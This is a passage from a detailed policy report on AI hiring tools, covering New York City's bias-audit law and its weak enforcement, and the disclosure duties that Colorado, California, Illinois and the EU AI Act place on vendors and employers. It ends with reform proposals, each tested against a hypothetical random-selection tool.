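| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 8 | 62.5% | 0.97 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 16 | 62.5% | 0.97 |
| Black or African American | 32 | 50.0% | 0.78 |
| Two or more races | 20 | 50.0% | 0.78 |
| Asian | 24 | 41.7% | 0.65 |
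| White | 40 | 37.5% | 0.58 |
| Hispanic or Latino men | 16 | 75.0% | 1.00 |
| Asian women | 12 | 25.0% | 0.33 |

The ratios in the first two lines satisfy the four-fifths rule, but four racial groups have ratios below 0.80, with white applicants lowest. Of the 14 combinations of race and sex, ten have ratios below 0.80, and Asian women have the lowest, 0.33. But only 12 Asian women applied, and three of them scored above the median. If two more had done so, their ratio would have been about 0.56.

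According to a note, the tool also scored 15 people whose race or sex was unknown. The table includes fewer than 15 Asian women, so those 15 people could change some of the ratios considerably.

A rejected Asian applicant could show this summary to a lawyer as a first sign of disparate impact. But the applicant still wouldn't know what the tool counts as culture fit, what score the employer required, or whether people with high scores did the job well.

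The other example pools several employers' records, and its results look much better. Its only ratio below 0.80 is 0.789, for Native American women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17. One more selection would have raised the ratio to about 0.90. Because these women make up less than 2% of the data, the auditor is allowed to leave their ratio out. The summary must still give their number and selection rate, so a reader who knew the formula could calculate the ratio.

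### Looking for the audits

Few employers posted audit results at first. After the law took effect, Fleischer-Black could find only five companies' results, even with tips from lawyers and auditors (*NYC AI Audit Law*).

The largest search of employers' websites took place in October and November 2023. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to look for audits and notices as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, with 11 employers posting both.

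Most of the employers hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to, say, warehouse or restaurant jobs. The researchers also drew their sample from a list that included employers they already knew had posted audits, so the 5% with an audit may be higher than the share among similar employers.

The study can't show whether the other 95% broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use a hiring tool, or might use one in a way that the law doesn't cover. It might have sent its notices by email, which the students would have missed because they didn't apply for any jobs. It might also have broken the law, perhaps because it had never heard of it or because it had an audit done and decided not to publish it. These employers all look the same from outside, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance", so nobody can calculate what share of employers obeyed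 the law.

The researchers also emailed the employers, with help from Consumer Reports, and 26 replied. Twenty-three said the law didn't apply to them. Two supplied audits that the search had missed, and one said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

The documents were hard to find even when they existed. In unsuccessful searches, students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit. Some employers put the information in their website's footer, others in a list of frequently asked questions, often among privacy notices and diversity reports. Only 31% of the documents that students thought might be audits were audits. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying that the law didn't cover its tool.

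Finding an audit didn't help job seekers much either. None of the reports explained enough for them to decide whether to apply, and the law doesn't require the reports to explain even that a lower ratio means a larger gap between groups. An applicant who understood the ratio would still have had nothing to compare it with, because employers don't have to publish pass rates for human recruiters.

### What the posted audits contain

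For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, which contained 116 audits because one report can cover several tools or jobs. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, America's largest companies by revenue.

Eleven firms conducted the audits. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each produced 20% of the reports, and BABL AI, which also audited Harver's tools, produced 16%.

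Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 impact ratios (2.3%) were below 0.80, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53% of audits. Much of the difference arises because the first study counted ratios and the second counted audits. A complete audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and 14 for combinations of the two. If each ratio had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.80, independently of the others, about 42% of complete audits would contain at least one.

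The 53% doesn't mean that half the tools discriminate. Some of the low ratios probably come from very small groups. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women overall. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of the white rate. The other sets showed no clear pattern.

A bigger problem is that 83% of audits were missing the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, the people left out far outnumbered those counted. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing data could change the ratios. Suppose 50% of group A and 45 of 100 people in group B passed, a ratio of 0.90, and the audit left out 50 more applicants because their race was unknown. If all 50 belonged to group B and none passed, that group's pass rate would be 30% (45 of 150) and the ratio would be 0.60. If they had all passed instead, the ratio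 would be 1.27.

Under these extreme assumptions, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.80. The researchers acknowledge that the missing people probably don't all come from one group. When they assumed that the missing people had the same mix of races and sexes as everyone else, the share fell to 28%.

Test data caused stranger problems, although only 16% of reports used them. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit measured the function instead of the tool. Another set of test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

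JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue tools, and many of the figures were identical, probably because the auditor, DCI, had used the same underlying analysis. This can be legal, since the law allows audits to pool data from several employers, but a Burlington applicant can't tell from pooled figures how Burlington's own applicants fared.

The audits often left out basic facts too. In 86% of them, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find the date when the employer began using the tool, though the law requires it, and in 62% they couldn't find the type of job. They found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers had replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address, so readers could no longer compare the two.

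Some companies nevertheless made sweeping claims. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version apparently didn't include the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had given a tool a failing result.

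### The auditors' side

Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed people in the auditing industry for *Auditing Work* (2024), a companion to the Cornell study. According to Wright and colleagues, the interviewees said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market break the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit.

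The best evidence that employers are hiding bad results comes from interviews, which don't show how many employers do this. One case in the Cornell study is consistent with it: an employer posted an audit with ratios below 0.80 in two demographic categories, then removed it before the students began their search. The employer may have removed the audit because it stopped using the tool in New York, but it didn't answer the researchers' questions.

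Auditors also told Groves and colleagues that they struggled to get the data they needed, as Gerchick and colleagues report. The auditors worried that the law was vague enough to let employers choose favourable data.

### The Comptroller checks the agency

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, published a review of the DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The DCWP had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The DCWP hadn't used its enforcement workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

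Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. They write for DCI, which sells these audits and would probably gain from stricter enforcement. Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of employers with published audits, and all 32 companies came from those lists. The comparison therefore shows how carefully the agency read what employers posted, but it doesn't cover employers that posted nothing.

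The agency relied on complaints to find those employers, but complaints were hard to file. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, 75% went to the wrong place. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

DCWP's complaint page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, takes complaints about employers that used a covered tool without an audit, a posted summary or the required notices. Even with a working telephone line, most applicants would have little to report, because those who received no notice usually don't know that the employer used a tool.

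The DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), its head at the time had already told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and took "an education-first approach".

The agency accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, check that employers renew their audits every year, and ask for demonstrations of the software. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found. It said it might look at some of those violations.

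The agency has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. By April, Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) was advising companies to reassess how they comply with the laws the agency enforces. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the DCWP now has more money and staff and a new research division, and lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities. In the autumn, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. No fine under Local Law 144 seems to have become public by early December 2026.

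### Why did the law produce so little?

Some employers have no audit because they stopped using the software. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some stopped even though nobody was enforcing the law. That may count as a success, but only if the recruiters who replaced the software are less biased than it was, and no one has measured that.

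The narrow definition probably accounts for many more. The law firm Fisher Phillips says employers can properly conclude that the law doesn't apply to them if human managers play the predominant role in decisions. Of the 26 employers that answered the Cornell researchers, 23 said it didn't apply to them. Some may be wrong, like the British employers that misjudged their own systems when the ICO asked. A New York employer that lets software reject half its applicants before anyone reads their applications is covered, even if its managers carefully review the other half.

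Legal risk, unlike the definition, can explain why employers with covered tools paid for audits and didn't post them. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, but an employer that nobody investigates pays nothing. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.60 gives every rejected applicant evidence for the first step of a disparate impact case. A lawyer may reasonably conclude that withholding the audit is safer, even though it breaks the city's law.

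This explanation also fits the 2023 reports, which contained very few low ratios. It fits the later audits less well, because about half of them included a low ratio and were still posted. Employers may worry less about a low ratio for a small group than about one that affects hundreds of applicants.

Weak enforcement made each of these choices less risky for employers. It also left researchers unable to tell how much each one mattered, because only an investigator with legal powers can find out what software an employer uses and how much weight the employer gives the score. Wright and colleagues thought the DCWP had no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that the agency had this power and rarely used it. If the agency questioned a random sample of large employers, it could find out in a few months how many used a covered tool without an audit.

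Better enforcement would produce more audit summaries, but the law doesn't require employers to publish any evidence of validity.

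## What do the laws taking effect in 2026 and 2027 require vendors and employers to disclose?

New York City makes employers publish pass rates. The newer state laws and the European Union's AI Act mainly require other documents, such as vendors' instructions to employers and employers' notices to applicants. Colorado's law, which replaced a stricter one, is the most detailed American example.

### Colorado's two acts

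Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, required vendors and employers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact that result from using an AI system. A vendor had to tell its customers how it had evaluated the system's performance before selling it. It also had to post a statement on its website about the kinds of high-risk systems it sold and how it managed the risk of discrimination. Most employers had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact at least once a year, and post their own statement.

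None of this took effect. The legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026, then replaced the act with SB 26-189. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the replacement passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, within two weeks of its introduction. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that the new law omits the duty of reasonable care, the impact assessments, the risk management programme and the duty to notify the attorney general of algorithmic discrimination.

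For an employer that wants to know whether a tool works, the biggest loss is probably the vendor's duty to explain how it evaluated the tool's performance. A vendor could have met that duty by reporting only that its software agreed with human raters, but the employer would at least have learned what the vendor tested.

### What a vendor must tell an employer

SB 26-189 covers automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which uses personal data to produce outputs, such as scores or rankings, that help someone make a decision about a person. From 1 January 2027, the vendor of a tool that materially influences hiring decisions must give each employer documentation. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology* lists what it has to cover:

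1. The uses the vendor intends, and any it knows to be harmful or inappropriate.
2. The categories of data it used to train the tool.
3. The tool's known limitations and risks, and when employers shouldn't use it.
4. Instructions for using the tool, monitoring it and having a person review its decisions.
5. Anything else the employer reasonably needs for its own disclosures.

The vendor must also tell employers about material updates within a reasonable time, which should help keep accurate documents from going out of date.

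The list doesn't include a validation study or an impact ratio. The closest item is the tool's known limitations. Suppose a vendor tests its tool on warehouse staff and finds that its scores have a correlation of 0.02 with their performance. The vendor then has to disclose that limitation, while a vendor that has never tested its equally useless tool has nothing to disclose. This requirement therefore gives vendors one more reason not to run a validation study.

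The attorney general can add detail by making rules. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, did not require test results either, but it did require vendors to give instructions for monitoring the tool, including, where appropriate, by collecting and analysing aggregate data. An employer could therefore receive instructions for checking the tool without the results of any checks the vendor had made.

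The Colorado Department of Law evidently saw the gap. In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), it asked whether vendors should have to disclose any testing they had performed, along with their methods and results. It also asked whether vendors that had done no testing should have to say so, a requirement that would cover the second vendor in the example.

The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November 2026. The act itself does not require performance or validity results, so employers can count on getting these results only if the rule on vendor documentation or their own contracts require them.

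The August draft also covered vendors that build a hiring tool on another company's technology, such as a general language model. These vendors would have to get the original developer's documentation, as far as they reasonably could, and pass it on to employers. Employers would then have both companies' documents, but neither company would have to find out how well the finished tool picks employees.

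Under the draft, vendors could withhold trade secrets, but they would have to state the legal basis and still provide enough information to satisfy the act. If the rules required a correlation and a sample size, trade secrecy would be weak grounds for withholding them, because these figures would rarely reveal how a model works.

### When does a score count?

These duties apply only if a tool "materially influences" a decision. Under the act, the tool's output must affect the outcome and be more than a "de minimis", or negligible, factor. The department considered defining a negligible factor either as one whose impact was trifling or incidental, or as one that wasn't substantial, for example because other information played a significantly larger role.

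The October draft used the second definition, which is easier on employers. The US Chamber of Commerce supported that choice in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026).

If a tool produces a score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews it before or during the decision-making process, the law presumes that it influenced the decision. The employer then has to produce evidence that it didn't. Staney (2026) quotes the adopted text in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a recruiting newsletter. The rules put the burden on the employer because outsiders can rarely disprove an employer's claim that a score hardly mattered.

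Staney also describes a hiring example in the rules, in which a manager interviews the candidates and looks at samples of their work, but also sees their AI scores. Because the manager saw the scores, the law presumes that they mattered. The manager can probably rebut this presumption by showing that they reviewed substantial other information and had enough time, authority and expertise to do so. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else can't rebut it.

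In earlier drafts, the presumption applied only if the decision was consistent with the score. Crenshaw objected that this confuses correlation with causation, since a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently. The objection is fair, because a good reviewer and a good tool should agree most of the time. According to Staney, the adopted text instead makes a decision that goes against the score one of the things an employer can use to rebut the presumption. This seems to broaden the presumption, since it now starts with any score the employer has reviewed.

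The presumption makes Colorado's law much broader than New York City's. An employer that gives equal weight to a software score, a recruiter's rating and a work sample falls outside New York City's law, but Colorado's law would presume that the score mattered. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* noted that even the draft presumption covered most résumé-ranking software and most screening tools in applicant tracking systems.

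The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* doesn't cover using a tool to summarise or organise information for human review, as long as the tool doesn't produce a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. An applicant could still miss out on an interview if a language model reduces a five-page résumé to three sentences and leaves out a qualification. The exclusion may lead some vendors to sell summaries instead of scores.

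### What an applicant receives

Before using a covered tool, the employer must give clear notice that it uses one and explain how to get more information. A prominent public notice is enough, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, the employer must also describe the decision and the tool's role in it in plain language. It must explain how the applicant can find out the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. The applicant can ask to see that data, correct factual errors in it, and have a person review the decision, to the extent commercially reasonable.

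The August draft was much more detailed. It required employers to disclose a score and the personal data behind it if the score was one of the principal reasons for rejecting someone. Citing internal standards alone wasn't enough. The October draft still let applicants request their scores. Crenshaw wanted to limit these requests to the underlying categories of data, partly because people might use the scores to work out how a model operates.

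Suppose an applicant learns that the software gave her 42 out of 100, based on her employment history. If the software missed one of her jobs, she can have the record corrected but not the score, because the right to correction doesn't cover opinions, predictions or scores. She also has no right to learn whether people who score 42 do the job worse than people who score 80.

The applicant also doesn't learn how other applicants fared. The August draft allowed but didn't require an employer to publish its tool's most common outputs and the percentage of people who received each one. Even those figures wouldn't show pass rates by race or sex.

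The right to human review could matter more to individual applicants. Staney reports that under the adopted rules the employer has 10 days to confirm a request and 45 days to finish the review, and that AI "may not assist". An employer that gets 10,000 applications for 100 jobs rejects about 9,900 people. If only 2% of them ask for a review, the employer would have nearly 200 to do, so employers will probably argue about what is commercially reasonable.

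Those reviews could also provide evidence about the tool's quality. If reviewers overturned 40 of the 200 decisions, the employer would have good reason to doubt its software, though people who ask for a review may have stronger cases than most. The August draft required employers to record whether the reviewer had approved, modified or overridden the tool's output, but did not require them to publish the totals.

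Colorado already has a disclosure rule that comes closer to addressing quality. The Code of Colorado Regulations requires certain notices about automated profiling to state whether anyone has evaluated the system for accuracy, fairness or bias, and the outcome. But the rule is part of the state's general privacy law, which doesn't treat job applicants as consumers. A prospective tenant may therefore be entitled to more information about the quality of profiling software than a job applicant is.

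### Who enforces the Colorado act

Only the attorney general can enforce SB 26-189, which treats a violation as a deceptive trade practice. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if a fix is possible, before taking action. A vendor that never wrote its documentation could presumably write it during those 60 days. Vendors and employers must keep compliance records for at least three years, so investigators should have records to examine.

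Crenshaw reports that the attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. In a challenge by the AI company xAI, a court has also paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules.

The act gives applicants no new right to sue, but it sets out how courts should divide fault between the vendor and the employer in discrimination suits under existing law. It also voids contract clauses that indemnify a party for its own discriminatory acts involving these tools (Holland & Knight, 2026), so a vendor can't use its standard contract to make employers pay for the vendor's own discrimination. This restriction may do more than the documentation duty to make vendors test for bias.

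### California's privacy rules

Two California agencies have each issued rules on hiring software. The privacy agency's rules on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027 and cover job applicants. They apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million or handling the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households. Colorado's act has no such threshold and also covers non-profits, as Zweifel-Keegan explains.

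The technology itself can be quite simple. National Law Review notes that even a spreadsheet can count if it replaces human decision-making. But the rules cover a tool only if it makes the decision without human involvement, which requires a reviewer who:

- knows how to interpret the output
- analyses it along with any other relevant information
- has the authority to change the decision.

A Colorado employer needs similar facts to rebut the presumption. In California, such facts exempt the tool from the rules. Under those rules, an employer must notify applicants if it automatically rejects the bottom half by score, but not if its recruiters properly review every score.

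A covered employer must give applicants a notice before using the tool. The notice must describe the kinds of personal information that affect the output, what the output is and how the employer uses it. Applicants can later ask for the tool's output about them and an explanation of how it processed their information to produce that output. Like Colorado's disclosures, these disclosures describe one person's case and give no pass rates.

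California also lets people opt out of automated decisions, unless the business offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. An employer doesn't have to offer job applicants the opt-out if it uses an automated tool solely to assess how well they could do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating.

Of the American rules, this exception comes closest to making validity a condition of using a hiring tool as the employer wishes. For example, an employer that screens applicants with a reaction-time game could refuse opt-outs only if the game helped identify good workers. An earlier draft required the employer to evaluate the tool first, but the final text requires only that the tool work and doesn't specify any evidence. Employers can therefore decide for themselves that their tools qualify, and perhaps no one will check unless a regulator investigates.

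Covered employers must also write a risk assessment for such tools, and vendors may have to supply facts for it. The employer must give the assessment to the privacy agency or the attorney general on request, but doesn't have to publish it or show it to applicants.

### California's civil rights rules

California's Civil Rights Council writes the rules under the state's employment discrimination law. Its regulations on automated decision systems have been in force since October 2025, and they cover tools that assist a human decision as well as those that make one. In them, the Council explains how the existing ban on discrimination applies to software, but it doesn't require any new public statement. For example, it warns that a tool that measures reaction time may discriminate against people with certain disabilities, which is relevant to game-based assessments.

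The most important provision for disclosure makes evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim and to any defence. The quality, scope and recency of the testing matter, as do the results and what the employer did about them. Testing doesn't give an employer immunity, but one that tested recently, found a gap and fixed it has a better defence. Ignoring a gap it found probably makes its position worse.

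This could change the calculation of an employer that would prefer not to know. In the earlier invented example, testing had an expected cost of $110,000. Not testing cost only $30,000, because just 2% of employers with a bad tool ever lost a lawsuit. Suppose the absence of any testing made it easier for applicants to win, and the chance of losing rose to 8%:

0.30 × 0.08 × $5,000,000 = $120,000

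Testing would then be slightly cheaper. Nobody knows how much the rule will actually change the odds.

The rule may also reduce secrecy. In the Workday case, the vendor kept its bias-testing data confidential because its lawyers had run the tests. A company that wants to use privileged test results in its defence generally has to show them to the other side. Even then, the evidence may be available only to the parties.

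Employers must keep the data from these systems for four years, including applicant data and outcomes. This should make it easier to calculate pass rates in a lawsuit. However, the rules do not require anyone to do anti-bias testing. As under federal law, an employer must show that its tool is job-related only if the tool has an adverse impact.

SB 947, a bill that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in early 2026, concerns current employees. As introduced, it would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, and would require a person to check the system's output independently. That could help a worker whom software wrongly flags as unproductive, but it would not give rejected applicants any information about the tool that screened them.

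### Illinois

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective 1 January 2026, bars employers from using AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion or several other employment decisions if the effect is discriminatory. It also bars them from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. Where people live is often closely related to their race.

An employer must give notice that it is using AI for these purposes, and the statute leaves the state's Department of Human Rights to set rules on when and how. The statute doesn't require the employer to disclose test results, pass rates or the data behind a score. It describes the notice as going to "an employee", although the listed purposes include recruitment and hiring, where most of the people affected are applicants.

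The notice could still help an applicant who already suspects discrimination. People in Illinois can file a charge with the department and may later go to court, whereas Colorado's act leaves enforcement to the attorney general. But an applicant who knows only that an employer uses AI would need much more evidence to show a disparity.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires much more documentation than any of the American laws. It classes recruitment and selection software as high-risk, including tools that filter applications or evaluate candidates. An amendment postponed the requirements for these tools from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Tools already on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, so some systems now screening applicants could go years without having to comply.

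The vendor, which the Act calls the provider, must prepare technical documentation before selling the tool. The documentation must describe how the vendor tested and validated the system, the data and metrics it used, and any potentially discriminatory impacts. It must also include dated and signed test reports and cover how accurate the system is for the specific groups of people it is intended to be used on. National authorities can demand the documentation, but employers and applicants have no general right to see it.

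Employers get instructions for use, which must state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy that the vendor has tested and that users can expect, and the metrics used to measure it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give the system's performance for particular groups. A Colorado employer has no right under the act to any of these figures.

The vendor also has to register the tool in a public EU database. The entry gives the tool's purpose, a basic description of the information it uses and how it works, and the electronic instructions for use. If vendors comply, anyone should be able to look up a hiring tool's accuracy figures, which would be much better than what the websites Raghavan and colleagues reviewed in 2019 offered.

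The Act calls for a level of accuracy appropriate to the system's intended purpose, but the vendor defines that purpose and so can influence which measure of accuracy is relevant. In its 2025 explainability statement, HireVue reports an average correlation of 0.69 between its software's scores and human ratings, while the studies with five employers found an average correlation of 0.24 between scores and job performance. The first figure seems to be the relevant one if a vendor says its tool is for scoring interview answers as a trained person would, but a vendor that says its tool predicts job performance should report the second. A cautious vendor has an obvious reason to choose the first description.

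An authority could object that no employer buys interview scores for their own sake, and that a tool intended for recruitment should help choose good recruits. That is a reasonable reading of the Act, but not the only one. Technical standards could settle the question by specifying job performance as the outcome for hiring tools.

Before a hiring tool goes on sale, the vendor assesses its own compliance and signs a declaration, and no outside body has to check the tool. National authorities can investigate afterwards, and fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. These fines are a much greater threat than New York's $1,500 a day, if the authorities have staff who can tell a good validation study from a bad one.

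Employers must also tell applicants that they are using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. As in Colorado, applicants can learn why the software led to a rejection but may not learn whether that reason is related to the job.

### The laws side by side

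| Law | Who discloses | To whom | Does the public see it? | Is validity evidence required? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employer | Applicants and the public | Yes, pass rates by race and sex | No | An independent auditor, then the city, mainly after complaints |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Vendor and employer | Vendor to employer, employer to applicant | Usually only a notice that the employer uses a tool | Not by the act, only "known limitations" | Attorney general |
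| California, privacy rules | Employer | Applicants, and regulators on request | At most the notice before use | No, but the tool must work if the employer refuses opt-outs under the hiring exception | Privacy agency and attorney general |
| California, civil rights rules | Employer or vendor, once there is a claim | The other side, an investigator or a court | Only if it comes out in court | Only to justify an adverse impact | Civil Rights Department and courts |
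| Illinois, Human Rights Act | Employer | Employees, for uses that include hiring | Not necessarily | Only to justify a discriminatory effect | Department of Human Rights and courts |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Vendor and employer | Employers, authorities and applicants | Yes, a database entry with the instructions for use | Accuracy figures, but not necessarily for job performance | The vendor before sale, then national authorities |

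None of these laws clearly requires a vendor to publish evidence that its scores predict job performance. Under the American laws, employers need this evidence mainly to defend themselves when challenged, so some may never need it. The public gets pass rates in New York City, but elsewhere in the United States it learns little more than that a tool exists. The EU's database could eventually show much more, though vendors will choose the accuracy figures and check them themselves before sale.

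## What would a disclosure rule have to require to reveal quality?

A good way to test any disclosure rule is to apply it to a tool that picks applicants at random. Such a tool can get excellent results in a bias audit, although its scores are unrelated to job performance. If its vendor could obey the rule in full and still publish a respectable disclosure, the rule doesn't reveal quality.

The Uniform Guidelines fail this test. When there is no adverse impact, they encourage employers to use valid procedures but do not require it (eCFR, the online federal regulations). The random tool would also pass some of the much stronger rules that reformers have proposed.

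### Proposals from researchers

Raghavan and colleagues ended their study of 18 vendors with five recommendations. They called for more transparency and wanted vendors to monitor differential validity as well as disparate impact. They warned that tests of outcomes need data from representative applicants and don't show whether each input is appropriate. They suggested reconsidering the legal standard of validity, because machine learning can find correlations that nobody understands and that may be ethically problematic. They also wanted vendors to use de-biasing techniques to look for less discriminatory models, and the EEOC to clarify how the law applies to these techniques.

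These recommendations don't specify which results a vendor should publish. The random tool's scores have zero correlation with performance for both men and women, so its vendor could truthfully report that it found no differential validity. A rule would have to require the correlation for each group, since the difference between the two correlations alone would make the tool look good.

In their Brookings Institution brief, Raghavan and Barocas raise policy questions rather than propose requirements, but they warn that a good overall result can hide a tool's failure on a minority group.

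In *An Auditing Imperative for Automated Hiring Systems* (2021), the legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa went further and argued for mandatory internal and external audits. Employers would keep records of applications and could display a certification mark if they passed an external audit. The Regulatory Review's *Combatting Discrimination in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023) explains that Ajunwa would have the EEOC audit and certify tools before companies use them, or have Congress assign oversight of the audits to a non-governmental body. Employers would store demographic data separately, so that regulators could measure disparate impact without recruiters seeing the data.

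Applicants could understand a mark much more easily than a table of impact ratios. But if the certifier checked only for disparate impact, the random tool would earn the mark, and the public would have an official reason to trust it. The EEOC is also a less likely certifier now than it was in 2021, because it is turning away from disparate impact.

### The Civil Rights Standards

The most detailed proposal is *Civil Rights Standards for 21st Century Employment Selection Procedures* (2022), by the Center for Democracy & Technology, the American Civil Liberties Union, Upturn and three other organisations. It would cover any standardised or automated assessment that a vendor sells, or that an employer uses on at least 100 workers a year.

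Before anyone used such a tool, an auditor licensed by the enforcement agency would have to identify the essential functions of the job and show that the tool validly measures people's ability to perform them. The auditor would also test for adverse impact and look for less discriminatory alternatives. Audits would be repeated at least once a year, and the agency would have to approve each tool before an employer could use it for a particular job.

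The information would come in three layers:

1. Applicants would get a short form explaining what the tool measures, how it does so, and how that relates to the job.
2. The public would get a detailed summary of every audit, including its findings on validity. Employers and vendors would post the summaries and file them with the agency, which would put them on its own website within seven days.
3. The agency and auditors could demand the data, the code and the other records behind the summaries.

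The random tool's vendor could write a decent short form, perhaps claiming that the tool measures decisiveness and that the job calls for quick decisions. But the vendor would fail at the audit, because no honest auditor could show that the tool is valid. The central website would also make audits much easier to find than they are in New York.

Some tools that do predict performance might also fail. Even if a tool's scores correlate with job performance, the Standards require the employer or vendor to explain why the characteristics it measures should matter in the job. The Standards cite the résumé screener that favoured people called Jared. The concern is reasonable, because a tool can predict supervisors' ratings by learning the supervisors' prejudices. But a model like HireVue's weighs thousands of features, and nobody could give a separate reason for each. The Standards would also ban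 tools that analyse personality, although conscientiousness tests have some validity.

### Bills in Congress and other ideas

A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *No Robot Bosses Act* (2025), would bar employers with at least 11 workers from relying on a tool's output until its "efficacy" had been tested and validated. An independent party would have to test the tool for bias each year, and the results would be public. The employer would have to tell applicants what the tool measures and how that relates to the job, in wording close to the Standards' short form. A person would also have to corroborate the output, and applicants could appeal.

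The House text doesn't require anyone to publish efficacy results, so the public would see only the bias test, which the random tool passes easily. The vendor would still have to test efficacy, but the text doesn't define the term, so the vendor could try to satisfy the requirement by showing that the software processes applications quickly.

Representative Suzanne Bonamici introduced the House bill in December 2025 with support from 11 Democrats and one Republican, according to LegiScan's *US HB6371* (2025). Senator Edward Markey introduced the latest Senate version, the *No Robot Bosses Act* (2026), on 18 June 2026, and it went to committee.

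The *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025*, Senator Ron Wyden's bill in the U.S. Congress, would require much better information about performance. Large companies would have to write down what they count as success, test the system before and during use, compare the results, and look for differences between groups. They would also have to describe the process the software replaced, including its known failings. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would get a summary report before a system's first use and every year afterwards.

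But companies would have to do all this only "to the extent possible", and could explain why they hadn't tested performance instead of testing it. They would also choose their own definition of success. An FTC analyst might well notice that a vendor had never compared its tool's scores with job performance. Other people probably wouldn't, because the FTC would publish only aggregate findings and a limited part of the information, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2164 (119th) Bill Overview*. The FTC would have two years to write the rules, which would take effect two years later.

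The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which Representative Yvette Clarke introduced in December 2025, would require evaluations before deployment and yearly assessments. According to AGORA's *HR 6356 Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025*, the bill aims to prevent discrimination and disparate impact and would let individuals sue. All these bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

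California has considered licensed verifiers for AI in general. The 2025 version of Senator McNerney's SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and certification would have given developers a defence in some lawsuits over injuries or property damage. That is a strong incentive to seek a certificate, but a general model could earn one without anybody checking whether a hiring tool built on it picks good employees. The Civil Rights Standards, by contrast, would bar an employer from mentioning the agency's approval in a discrimination case.

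A rule could also give researchers access to the data. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms. A similar right in hiring would have to cover employers as well as vendors, because employers hold the performance records.

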